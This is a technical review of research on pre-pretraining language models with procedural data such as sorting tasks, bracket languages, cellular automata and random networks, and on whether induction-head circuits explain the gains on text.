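The researchers then trained a new model on recall with a penalty that pushed three heads towards an entropy of 0.8. This model did much worse than the one with heads from Stack. A useful head therefore has to concentrate on the right tokens, and its low entropy seems to be a by-product of having learned which tokens are the right ones.

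The other explanation is that training gives the weights a better scale. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, recall fell from 99% to 17% and addition from 88% to 61%, close to the baselines of 11% and 59%. Sorting fell only from 99% to 94%, keeping about 70% of its gain over the 83% baseline.

This is convincing for recall and addition, but the paper reports the test only for the algorithmic tasks. Shinnick and colleagues had also run it on language, using small models that predicted the last token of a passage from a children's story. Accuracy was 40.2% from random weights, 41.6% after training first on nested brackets, and 41.1% with those trained weights shuffled. Almost two-thirds of the gain therefore remained after shuffling destroyed the learned arrangement. The full gain is only 1.4 points, so this fraction is uncertain, but it suggests that the scale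 of the weights may matter more for text than for recall.

Scale could also explain part of the savings on text and code, and nobody has run the shuffling test on the models that produced them. Stern and colleagues later erased a gain from automata by changing the scale of the starting weights, but they did not test Sort, Set or Union.

### Combining several kinds of data

If different data teach different skills, a mixture might teach several. In the first of two tests of this idea, Jiang and colleagues mixed Set and Union in various proportions, labelled the start of each sequence and kept the total number of tokens the same. Many mixtures gave lower perplexity than either task alone, on both Wikipedia text and Java code.

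Second, they built a tiny model from parts of two others, with attention layers from one trained on Set and MLP layers from one trained on the elementary automaton:

| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 59% | 76% | 83% | 57% |
| Attention from Set, the rest random | 89% | 81% | 54% | 98% | 81% |
| MLP from automaton, the rest random | 9% | 63% | 71% | 77% | 55% |
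| Attention from Set, MLP from automaton | 94% | 80% | 83% | 99% | 89% |

The combination works, which is remarkable because the two sets of layers had never trained together. But most of its advantage over the attention layers from Set comes from reversed addition, where it reverses a loss and does only slightly better than random weights. The automaton's MLP layers do no better than random ones on their own, so they don't seem to add a separate skill to that of the attention layers. Jiang and colleagues call both experiments proofs of concept, and they did not try the second on text.

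### Reasoning and knowledge

Jiang and colleagues suggest that procedural data could eventually help with "disentangling knowledge acquisition from reasoning". Ordinary text teaches a model facts and how to use them at the same time, and some researchers think this is why models often rely on superficial patterns. Training first on procedural data, which contains no facts, might teach the reasoning separately.

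Part of this is true by construction, since lists of random tokens contain no facts about the world. Direct measurements also show that tiny models improve at particular algorithmic tasks and that larger models need less text to reach a given loss.

The claim that the first effect causes the second is an inference, and the results for Union are evidence against it. In the tiny models, Union improved multiplication but worsened sorting and both kinds of addition, and it had no effect on recall. Yet Jiang and colleagues chose Union as the task for their largest models, where it saved a third of the text. They did not include nested brackets, which greatly improved recall, among the three tasks they selected for text. The skills in the small tests therefore don't predict which data will help with language, and the benefit for language may come from something those tests don't measure.

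None of the experiments tested whether reasoning and knowledge are any more separate after a model has trained on text, which someone would need to know to inspect or restrict them separately. The benchmarks do not separate the two either. Scores rose by 0.9 points on school science questions and by 0.7 on choosing a plausible continuation for a passage, and both tests involve facts as well as inference.

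Selective transfer does not provide the missing evidence. Many researchers think that MLP layers store much of a model's factual knowledge, but for prose, they were the most useful layers to transfer from training on data without facts. All the weights also keep changing during text training, so we can't infer much about where the finished model does its reasoning from which layers were useful to transfer.

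The benefit may not be limited to reasoning. The project page of Jiang and colleagues also reports a 1.7% gain in accuracy for models that classify photographs, after a first phase on procedural data that used 1% of the training budget. Classifying photographs has little to do with sorting lists or tracking a stack, so procedural data may also give transformers a starting point from which they learn many kinds of data more easily.

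## Random rules: cellular automata and untrained networks

Researchers choose an algorithm such as sorting for the operation it teaches, but they can also have a program pick rules at random. The resulting sequences differ from strings of random tokens, in which the earlier tokens don't help predict the next one. The program follows the same rule throughout a sequence, so a model can infer the rule from the beginning and use it to predict the rest.

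Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, compares a monkey typing at random on a typewriter with one typing at random on a computer. The first would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but only by happening to hit every key correctly. The second would get there sooner, because it only needs to type a program that prints them, and the regularities of language make that program shorter than the text. Passing random input through a computation gives it structure that a model can learn.

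### Inferring a rule from context

In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell holds 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Suppose a program picks a rule at random, fills a row of six cells at random and updates the row three times. The row wraps around, so the first and last cells are neighbours.

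| Row | Cells | What it reveals about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 100→0, 000→0, 001→1, 010→1, 101→1 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 011→1, 111→0, 110→1 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 | Nothing new |

For example, the third cell of row 2 is 1, and the three cells above it are 0, 0 and 1, so the rule must turn 001 into 1.

The loss falls as the rule becomes clear. If all 256 rules are equally likely, every cell in row 1 is a fifty-fifty guess with a loss of one bit (using base-2 logarithms), so the row adds six bits. Row 2 adds five bits, because its last cell repeats a combination that has already appeared. Row 3 adds three bits. Its fifth cell adds none, since the fourth has just shown what happens to 111. Row 4 and all later rows add nothing. The total is 14 bits however long the sequence is, whereas random cells would add six bits per row indefinitely.

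A transformer trained on many such sequences, each with a new rule, gains little from memorizing any one of them. It does better by learning to find earlier places where the same combination occurred and check what followed.

### What pure noise does

Random tokens, the usual control, raised the loss by up to 0.030 in Hu and colleagues' study but lowered it slightly in Veitsman and colleagues' study. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) also measured a small drop in loss, from 3.627 to 3.621, in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. These effects are not negligible, since the best bracket language in Hu and colleagues' study lowered the loss by only 0.039.

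Hu and colleagues' results are informative to compare with Guo and colleagues' because both used a 160-million-parameter model, 500 steps of noise and the same collection of web text. Hu and colleagues drew their noise from a small set of symbols, whereas Guo and colleagues used the full text vocabulary of 50,304 tokens.

This may explain the conflict. A model cannot predict noise, but it can learn which tokens occur in it. After training on a few symbols, it gives almost no probability to the tens of thousands of other tokens. Hu and colleagues carried over every weight, including the output layer, so later training on text had to undo this. When the noise covers the full vocabulary, the best prediction is equal probability for every token, which is roughly what an untrained model already gives. Veitsman and colleagues reset the token-specific weights, which would remove the problem.

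If this is right, the bracket languages in Hu and colleagues' study had the same disadvantage because they used only 128 tokens, so their benefit may be larger than it looks. But this explanation would not account for why noise sometimes helps. One possible reason is that any training slightly changes the scale of the weights.

### Neural cellular automata

Elementary automata have only 256 rules. In the neural cellular automata of Lee and colleagues, a small random network takes the place of the rule table, so the supply of rules is practically unlimited. They make each training sequence as follows:

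1. They fill a 12-by-12 grid with random states from 0 to 9. The edges wrap around.
2. They give a small network random weights, about 600 of them, and never train it.
3. For every cell, the network reads the 3-by-3 block around it and gives each of the ten states a score. The program almost always picks the state with the highest score.
4. They repeat the update to produce a series of grids.
5. They cut each grid into 36 blocks of 2 by 2 cells and turn each block into a token. A block containing 3, 1, 4 and 1 becomes token 3 + 1×10 + 4×100 + 1×1000 = 1413, so there are 10,000 possible tokens.
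6. They compress the sequence with gzip, a common file-compression program, and keep it only if the compressed version is more than half the original size. This removes rules that quickly freeze or repeat.

The transformer then reads the tokens grid by grid and learns to predict the next token. A grid takes 38 tokens, including markers for its start and end, so a window of 1,024 tokens covers about 27 grids. The 164 million training tokens make about 160,000 sequences of that length, each with its own rule.

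This is much harder than the toy example. A 3-by-3 block of ten-state cells has a billion possible combinations, so the transformer can't rely on having seen each one and must generalize from similar blocks. To predict the 2-by-2 block in one token, it also needs information from a 4-by-4 area of the previous grid, which is spread over nine tokens, usually 31 to 45 positions back. Predicting automata therefore gives the model practice in both inferring a rule and looking up particular earlier tokens.

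### Results on text, code and mathematics

The main comparisons use models with 1.6 billion parameters. The table gives the final perplexity for each kind of first phase:

| Later data | None | Automata | Brackets | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |

Automata lowered perplexity by 4 to 6%, more than any other source. On code, their lead over brackets is very small.

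These models saw between 2.5 and 8 tokens of later data per parameter, short of the 20 or so that researchers consider the best use of a fixed computing budget. Lee and colleagues also ran longer tests on educational web pages, where the gain was 4% for the 1.6-billion-parameter model and 6% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens. But on the ordinary web pages, the gain shrank from 8.6% at 400 million parameters to 5.8% at 3 billion. The effect persists at these sizes but shows no consistent trend. It also depends on the starting weights. Stern and colleagues eliminated a 5.4% gain by changing them.

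The gains on reasoning tests were small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of problems solved rose from 3.8% to 4.4% with one attempt and from 36.6% to 37.9% with 32 attempts. Models that started on brackets did about as well. On one set of short programming problems, the share solved in 32 attempts rose from 17.0% to 21.5%, but on another it stayed at about 14%.

The largest gain was on BigBench-Lite, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, where the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. With a single attempt, the automaton model did no better than the baseline (15.0% against 15.4%). Many of these tasks are multiple choice, so a model that varies its answers more will hit the right one more often in four tries. The gain may reflect more varied guesses rather than better reasoning.

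Most of the benefit came from the attention layers. The MLP weights hurt performance on web pages but made almost no difference on code. After the automaton stage, the models had 22 times as many attention heads that match repeated sequences as untrained networks did. These heads are a component of induction circuits.

### How complex the rules should be

Lee and colleagues then varied the complexity of the automata, measured by gzip ratio. Models later trained on web pages benefited most from automata data that compress to more than 50% of their original size, and models later trained on code benefited most from data that compress to 30–40%. Web text is also less compressible than code, compressing to 60–70% of its original size compared with 32% for code. Lee and colleagues suggest matching the complexity of the synthetic data to that of the target data.

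This is a sensible guess, but it rests on only two kinds of later data and four bands of complexity. It is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. Automata with two states per cell produce simpler data than those with ten or fifteen, yet adding more of their data kept improving results on web text, while the benefit from the others levelled off. Gzip is also a crude measure of complexity because it cannot separate structure from disorder, and random tokens are harder to compress than any data with a visible pattern.

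In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) used elementary automata to study complexity. They trained a separate GPT-2 model on each rule, then froze each model's body and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks. The tasks were solving an easy and a hard version of a puzzle with changing shapes, predicting moves in chess games between strong players, and finding the best move in Nim, a game of taking objects from piles.

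Models trained on more complex automata generally did better. The correlation between complexity and performance was 0.73 for the easy puzzle, 0.39 for the hard one, 0.44 for chess and 0.63 for Nim. Complexity accounts for only about 15% of the variation between models on the hard puzzle. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the time order of each automaton's rows, the models learned the easy puzzle much more slowly, and some never reached the 80% target.

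Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best data lie at the "edge of chaos", between order and disorder. Models trained on some chaotic rules, including Rules 105 and 150, did poorly on the hard puzzle and chess, which they attribute to a lack of learnable patterns. But a positive correlation does not show that performance peaks in the middle. These two rules are also perfectly predictable. Rule 150 sets a cell to 1 when an odd number of the three cells above it are 1, and Rule 105 does so when the number is even. Knowing only two of the three cells does not help predict the result, so a partly correct solution does not improve a network's predictions. The rules may have been bad training data because they are hard to learn gradually, rather than because they are too random.

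### Untrained recurrent networks and noisy text

Guo and colleagues generated data with 1,000 recurrent neural networks of a simpler type than the LSTM. They gave the networks random weights and never trained them. To make a sequence, they chose one network and a random first token, then repeatedly drew the next token from the network's output and fed it back in.

They wanted to know whether this first phase would help a model cope with bad training text. During text training, they replaced some of the sequences with random tokens, then measured the loss on clean text. For the 160-million-parameter model, averaged over three runs, the losses were:

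| Share of text replaced | No first phase | Random tokens | Crossing brackets | Web text | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.621 | 3.619 | 3.613 | 3.603 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.654 | 3.645 | 3.635 | 3.628 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.710 | 3.703 | 3.703 | 3.681 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.792 | 3.798 | 3.786 | 3.761 |

The random networks did best in every row, and their advantage over the baseline grew from 0.024 on clean text to 0.057 when half the text was noise. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the advantage was 0.10 to 0.15. With 15% noise, that model matched the baseline's final loss with 49% less text, or about 45% less if we count the 65 million tokens of the first phase.

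Much of the growing advantage, which Guo and colleagues interpret as resistance to noise, can be explained more simply by the loss of real text. Replacing half the text with noise halves the amount of real text, and a head start matters more when a model has learned less. When they doubled the training time, the model with 50% noise saw as much real text as the clean model had in the original run. Its advantage was then only 0.031, close to the 0.024 on clean text.

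The first phase also seems to have had a more specific effect, changing what the models learned from noisy text. The researchers measured how much attention corrupted tokens give to earlier corrupted tokens, which is useless because the tokens are random. At the start of text training, the models with a first phase did this more than untrained ones, so the first phase had not taught them to ignore noise. Within 2,000 steps they did it less, mainly in the later layers, and the difference lasted. The method also lowered the loss more on naturally bad web text, such as directory listings and advertisements, than on cleaner pages.

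The data helped most when it came from many simple generators. The benefit nearly disappeared when the random networks had 512 or more hidden units instead of 64. A single network gave no benefit with 10% noise, ten gave a little, and about 1,000 gave the most. Imitation data that matched only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and runs of three gave almost no benefit, so the benefit apparently depends on longer patterns.

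However, the published settings do not seem to produce such patterns. The weights that feed each token into the random network have a typical size of 1/√50,304, or about 0.0045. With inputs this small, the network's scores for different tokens would differ by only about 0.01, and their probabilities by about 1%. The sequences would be almost identical to uniform noise, yet they helped much more than noise did. The code most likely uses larger weights than the paper describes. If it doesn't, the gain must come from something other than the structure of the sequences.

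### Solomonoff induction

Bloem offers a theoretical reason to expect random rules to help. It comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method for predicting any sequence that a computer could have produced. The method considers every program and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so one that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. It then predicts the next symbol by taking a weighted average of the predictions of the programs that fit the data so far. No computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish.

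The automaton example is a small version of this, with 256 equally weighted rules instead of all programs. Only eight of the rules fit row 2, and only one of those also fits row 3.

Bloem's analysis applies to any collection of random sources. If the program picks source c with probability p(c), the overall probability of a sequence x is:

m(x) = Σ p(c) · p_c(x)

Here p_c(x) is the probability that source c produces x. The sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so for every source:

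−log₂ m(x) ≤ −log₂ p_c(x) + log₂(1/p(c))

The left side is the total loss of someone who knows only the collection of sources. The first term on the right is the loss of someone who knows the true source. The difference is at most log₂(1/p(c)) bits, however long the sequence is. In the automaton example, this bound is log₂ 256 = 8 bits, which is exactly the loss from discovering the rule, separate from the six bits for the random first row. A transformer trained on samples from the collection gets closer to m as its loss falls, so it should learn to infer any source in the collection from context.

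Bloem passed random characters through LSTMs with random weights, then fed some of the output through new random LSTMs to build up more complex patterns. He trained a transformer on about 20 million of these sequences, then tested it on text and code without further training. It predicted Wikipedia, a German book and program code better than a simple model that counts which characters follow which in the same passage, and larger transformers did better. But it usually did worse than the simple model on artificial data, and it failed on some very easy patterns, such as six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. Bloem concedes that "universal" is a slight overstatement.

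When Bloem trained the model further on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, it converged about 1 million sequences sooner than a model with random weights. Each synthetic sequence therefore replaced about a twentieth of a real one, a far worse rate than Hu and colleagues achieved with brackets. Bloem argues that the extra training could still be worthwhile if many later models shared the same first phase. He adds, correctly, that a model trained only on random computation cannot contain private information or social biases from its data. That guarantee no longer holds once the model trains on text.

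The theory's guarantee is also weak for text. It applies only if the collection includes the source of the data, and it allows more extra loss the less likely that source is. A small network with random weights will practically never produce English. If the chance were 2 to the power of minus a billion, the formula would allow a billion bits of extra loss. So the theory explains how a model can learn to infer random rules, but experiments have to show whether this helps with English.

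### Epiplexity

It is also puzzling that a model can learn so much from the output of the automata in these experiments. A short program can generate each of them, and in classical information theory a deterministic computation cannot add information to its input.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) answer in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton with very simple rules, such an observer could predict any future grid by running the rules. An observer with limited time would do better to learn about the objects that emerge, such as "gliders" (small shapes that travel across the grid), and how they behave when they collide. The written rules don't describe these regularities, so a limited observer can learn more than the program contains.

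They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that such an observer can extract. A dataset can be described by a model of the data plus whatever the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the size of the model that makes this total description shortest, among models that run within a given time. The unpredictable remainder is a form of entropy. Random tokens have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no model improves on guessing. A constant sequence has little of either.

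A rough way to measure epiplexity is to train a network and take the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 over a million tokens, the area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million units. For noise, the curve is flat and the area is zero. Unlike gzip, this measure would distinguish complex automata from random ones.

Lee and colleagues use this idea to explain their results, arguing that a transformer can't simulate emergent patterns by brute force and so has to learn more abstract descriptions, as it does with language. The argument is weaker for their data than for the Game of Life. Their transformer receives the whole previous grid and predicts only one update ahead, so once it has inferred the rule, it can apply that rule without having learned anything about larger patterns. Predicting several steps ahead should make those patterns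 more useful, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to predict one step ahead transferred better than models trained to predict five. Finzi and colleagues themselves warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

### One rule or many

Lee and colleagues' other explanation is that automata force the model to infer a hidden rule from context. A model trained on text can improve for a long time by learning common words and phrases, but each automaton sequence follows a new rule and contains no familiar vocabulary.

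One way to test this is to vary the number of rules. A model that trains on a single rule can store it in its weights and has nothing to infer, so it should gain little that transfers. Guo and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since one random network was useless and 1,000 worked well. Zhang and colleagues' results fit less well. Each of their models saw only one rule, yet those trained on complex rules did better on puzzles and chess. These models also learned to attend to earlier rows, even though an elementary automaton's next row depends only on the current one.

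Both findings could be right, because Zhang and colleagues did not test language, and a frozen network may help with puzzles for reasons that don't apply to text. Lee and colleagues did not test using just one rule, so their results don't show how much of the 4 to 6% gain depends on inferring new rules.

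## Finding and copying earlier tokens

To work out an automaton's rule, a model has to find earlier places where the same pattern occurred. Copying or reversing a list also requires finding particular earlier tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the useful kinds of data share this requirement. On their account, pre-pretraining helps with text because it teaches a model to retrieve information from far back in its context, not because it teaches the model what grammar to expect.

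### Brackets in larger models

Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of text, over ten times as much as in the earlier bracket studies. They used four text mixtures, one made up entirely of web pages and three that added code, mathematics and, in one case, many academic papers. For each of the 12 combinations of model size and mixture, they compared a baseline with a model whose training began with 500 steps of k-Shuffle Dyck, about 1 billion tokens.

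They tested every model on BLiMP, verbatim retrieval and ten general benchmarks, which cover reading comprehension, science, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. Because scores fluctuate during training, they averaged the scores from six checkpoints in the second half of each run. They called an improvement stable if its average was larger than its standard deviation across those checkpoints.

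| Test | Settings that improved | Stable improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 11 of 12 | 10 |
| BLiMP | 9 of 12 | 1 |
| Verbatim retrieval | 12 of 12 | 7 |

The benchmark average rose by 0.8 points in the smallest models, 1.4 in the middle ones and 1.3 in the largest. If brackets helped mainly by teaching grammar, BLiMP should have improved about as reliably, but its only stable gain was 4.1 points in a 1-billion-parameter model, in the one setting where the benchmark average fell. That gain probably reflects a weak baseline run, because the baseline in that setting had the lowest BLiMP score of all 12, and a first phase on ordinary text raised the score by 3.7 points.

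The evidence that brackets improve retrieval is weaker than it looks in the table. Like Hu and colleagues, Yamaguchi and colleagues average the loss over the whole test passage, including the first appearance of the list and the sentences around it, which the model can't copy from earlier text. A model that gets slightly better at predicting English will therefore score better even if its retrieval hasn't improved. The improvements were between 0.02 and 0.09 on a loss of about 3.3, small enough for this to matter. Scoring the two appearances of the list separately would show how much of the improvement is retrieval.

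Gains in retrieval also correlate weakly with gains on the benchmarks, at about 0.2 across the 12 settings. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one setting, a 3-billion-parameter model trained mostly on web text, with three random seeds. The benchmark gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but verbatim retrieval got slightly worse in one of the runs. The strongest support for their view is that the largest benchmark gains, of 1.2 to 1.8 points, were in predicting the last word of a passage, which usually depends on something much earlier in it.

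### Longer training and 7 billion parameters

The benefit remained when Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter models for longer, on 100 billion tokens from each of two mixtures. The bracket models finished 1.6 and 1.2 points ahead on the benchmarks. On the second of these mixtures, the bracket model averaged 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while the baseline averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket model therefore needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens of text to match the baseline, after a first phase of about 1 billion tokens.

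The average gain on the same mixture was 0.6 points for the model with 7 billion parameters, about half as large as for the one with 3 billion. The larger model may have needed more text. It trained on about 11 tokens per parameter, compared with 33 for the smaller one, and its biggest gain, 1.0 points, came at the end of the run. Each of these long runs had only one seed.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the long runs at 14 checkpoints in total. The bracket model was ahead on the benchmarks every time, on verbatim retrieval ten times and on BLiMP four times. At the end of one run, it led by 1.6 points on the benchmarks but trailed by 15.5 points on BLiMP. A gap that large at a single checkpoint is probably noise, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that better grammar causes the other gains.

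All of these comparisons add a first phase to the text training, so the models that get it use more compute. When Stern and colleagues matched compute, a first phase did no better than training on more text.

The benefit also depends on the text that follows. On one mixture, raising the share of mathematics from 1.3% to 17% left the gain at about 2 points, but removing all web text, leaving only code and mathematics, cut it to 0.2. The retrieval explanation does not easily account for this drop, because programs also require a model to look up earlier names. But a model that has seen only code and mathematics is poorly prepared for English benchmarks, so they might not show a real improvement in retrieval. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter models showed no gain on the mixture with many academic papers, and nobody has explained why.

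### Which first phases help

Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared five first phases in models with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the change from the baseline, averaged over the four mixtures. For verbatim retrieval, a negative number is an improvement.

| First phase | Benchmarks | BLiMP | Verbatim retrieval (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out text | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.021 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
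| MP-Struct Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Two results count against the grammatical prior. Automata helped about as much as brackets, even though they have no grammar. Held-out text raised BLiMP scores slightly more than brackets did but barely changed the benchmarks.

Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the three successful kinds of synthetic data all require a model to find a specific earlier position: the opening bracket, the marker, or the same cell in the previous grid. The Set task, in which the model removes duplicates from a list, only requires it to track which tokens have appeared.

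This description of the tasks is inaccurate. A model can predict k-Shuffle Dyck by counting open brackets, without knowing where they opened, but for Set it must keep its place in the input list.

Set more likely failed because it damaged the network. The Set models' benchmark scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 points across checkpoints, compared with about 1 point or less for the other first phases. This looks like unstable training rather than a missing skill. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used a different design from Jiang and colleagues, whose smaller models gained from Set. Jiang's team trained only on the answers and then reset the embeddings. Yamaguchi's team kept the embeddings and, according to their published loss, trained on every token, including the random input list, which no model can predict.

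### The induction circuit

Benchmark scores cannot show how a model retrieves something. The best-understood mechanism is the induction circuit, which completes patterns that have already appeared. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that it plays a major role whenever language models learn from their context. Suppose a model has read "a b c a b". The last time b appeared, c came next, so c is a good guess now. The circuit makes this guess with two attention heads in different layers:

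| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
| Written by the previous-token head | – | "after a" | "after b" | "after c" | "after a" |

1. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes down which token it found there. Position 3 now holds both its own token, c, and the note "after b".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, turns the current token, b, into a query that means "find a position after b". Its keys come from the notes, so the query matches position 3. The head then reads the token at that position, c, and raises the probability that c comes next.

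*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that c and the second b have no information in common at first. The circuit therefore needs two layers, one to write the note and another to use it to match the two tokens.

The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers can detect it by giving the model a list of random tokens twice. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much attention a head gives to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average is the head's prefix-matching score. Fittschen and colleagues count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3, where chance would produce a score below 0.01. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B reach that level, and some score as high as 0.98.

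### Moving the circuit between models

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether a first phase passes on this circuit. They trained 127-million-parameter models on English, German, Turkish, k-Shuffle Dyck, or English with every word replaced by its word class, such as "noun". They then replaced the tokenizer and reset everything tied to particular tokens, and trained the models on different English text. After a first phase of 100 million words or symbols, perplexity was lower than the baseline by:

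| First phase | 10 million words of text | 30 million | 100 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | 21% | 3% | 1% |
| German | 35% | 14% | −4% | not tested |
| Turkish | 37% | 13% | −5% | not tested |
| Word classes | 12% | 10% | −1% | not tested |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3% | 8% | 4% | 3% |

The ranking depends on when the comparison stops. Human languages are far ahead at first, but brackets lead at the end. A first phase that is too short can also do lasting harm. Training first on only 1 million words of English, German or Turkish made perplexity 24 to 51% worse after 10 to 30 million words of later text, and it isn't clear why.

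In models first trained on English or word classes, the advantage grew as induction heads formed during text training. It peaked at about 30% for English and 17% for word classes, when the baseline had not yet formed induction heads. The advantage mostly disappeared between 15 and 30 million words, as the baseline formed them too.

Text training also reused the circuit from the earlier stage. The researchers trained the same English-trained network on text three times, with different embeddings, tokenizers and data order. Induction heads appeared at only four positions across the three runs, and three of those positions recurred in every run. When all three runs started from a single set of random weights instead, induction heads appeared at 12 positions, none of which recurred in every run.

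To test whether the circuit causes the advantage, they moved parts of the network. In grafting, they copied some components of the English-trained model into a model with random weights. In re-drawing, they gave the same components of the English-trained model new random weights and kept the rest. They then trained each model on 30 million words and measured how much of the original gain it achieved:

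| Components | Grafted | Re-drawn |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and these six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The first layer and the six circuit heads make up less than 8% of the model but account for most of the gain. With the circuit's weights replaced by new random values, all the other trained weights together produced only 6% of the gain.

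The six heads need the first layer because its MLP writes nearly the same vector at every position. This is useful to a previous-token head, which has to ignore what the tokens are and attend by distance alone. These models encode position by splitting each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotating every pair by an angle that grows with the position. If the query and key are otherwise constant, the strength of a match depends only on the distance d between them:

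score(d) = Σ Aₚ cos(θₚd − φₚ)

Here Aₚ is the strength of pair p, θₚ is how far it rotates per position, and φₚ is an offset that the model learns. For pairs that rotate quickly, setting φₚ equal to θₚ makes the score highest at d = 1, the previous token. Pairs that rotate slowly hardly change over short distances, so they can subtract a constant that suppresses all other positions. Without the fast pairs, one such head's attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.08. The induction heads rely mostly on slow pairs, which helps them match tokens at any distance.

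Finally, Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand in a model with random weights, using measurements of the English-trained model but none of its weights. After training on 30 million words of text, this model had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the English-trained model and 88.4 for the baseline. The hand-built circuit contained no English, and its weights had the usual starting scale, so neither knowledge of English nor better-scaled weights can explain the gain. The grafted circuit probably fell short of 100% because the transplant was imperfect, not because another skill was missing.

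This is the clearest causal evidence in the field of what a model retains from a first phase of training. It comes from one small architecture and one amount of text, and perplexity was the only measure.

### Brackets without the circuit

The model trained on k-Shuffle Dyck formed no induction heads in its first phase, and only one previous-token head carried over from that phase. During text training, it formed induction heads no earlier than the baseline did, and they appeared at 19 different positions across three runs. Its advantage over the baseline peaked at about 15% after 4 to 5 million words, before any model had induction heads, and then settled at about 5% for the rest of the 100-million-word run.

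*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) may help explain why brackets don't produce the circuit. The researchers trained small models on data in which they controlled how often tokens recur and how reliably the same token follows each time. When a token had the same successor only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. The formula they fitted puts the minimum reliability at about 16%. In k-Shuffle Dyck with 64 types of bracket, the generator chooses from so many options that the bracket that last followed "(" follows it again only about 1% of the time, so copying it is almost useless. Sequences of word classes, which did produce the circuit, repeat much more reliably because a noun often follows "the" or an adjective.

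The single previous-token head probably doesn't explain the benefit of brackets either. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that inserting the output of a layer with previous-token heads into a model with random weights raised the highest prefix-matching score only from 0.076 to 0.122, well below what a working circuit would score.

Aoyama and colleagues also found a formula for when induction heads appear in models trained on ordinary text:

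N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens, B is the number of sequences in each batch, and C is the length of each sequence. Model size makes no significant difference. Fittschen and colleagues used batches of 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives about 39 million tokens, or 27 million words. This is within the range of 15 to 30 million words they observed.

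For Yamaguchi and colleagues, who used batches of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, it puts the formation of induction heads at about 700 million tokens. The averages they report begin at about 10 billion tokens, by which time every baseline should have had induction heads. Their control should have formed them during its first phase, on 1 billion tokens of text, yet that phase helped very little. They did not check for induction heads, so this is a prediction. If it is right, forming induction heads early cannot explain gains that last for 100 billion tokens.

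The small study and the large one are therefore compatible. English gives a model a circuit that it would soon have learned from the text anyway, so the advantage is large but brief. Brackets give it something else, which helps less at first but for longer. But the evidence for this in the small models is limited. The 3% lead after 300 million words comes from a first phase of 100 million brackets, and models that had trained on 1 to 30 million brackets finished within 1% of the baseline.

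### Different kinds of retrieval

Training on automata may teach models a form of retrieval closer to induction. Lee and colleagues found many more prefix-matching heads after such training, and *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) analyses how a transformer could use these heads to continue an automaton. One head attends to earlier cells whose neighbours had the same values as the current cell's neighbours, then reads what those cells became. If the rule is deterministic, every match gives the same next value, so the head can average over all of them. This extends the induction circuit from matching one token to matching a neighbourhood. But nobody has transplanted these heads into another model to test whether they cause the gain on text.

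The number of induction heads is also a poor guide to how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate built-in component for copying. With 1.7 billion parameters, they copied random sequences better than ordinary models, although they had only 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

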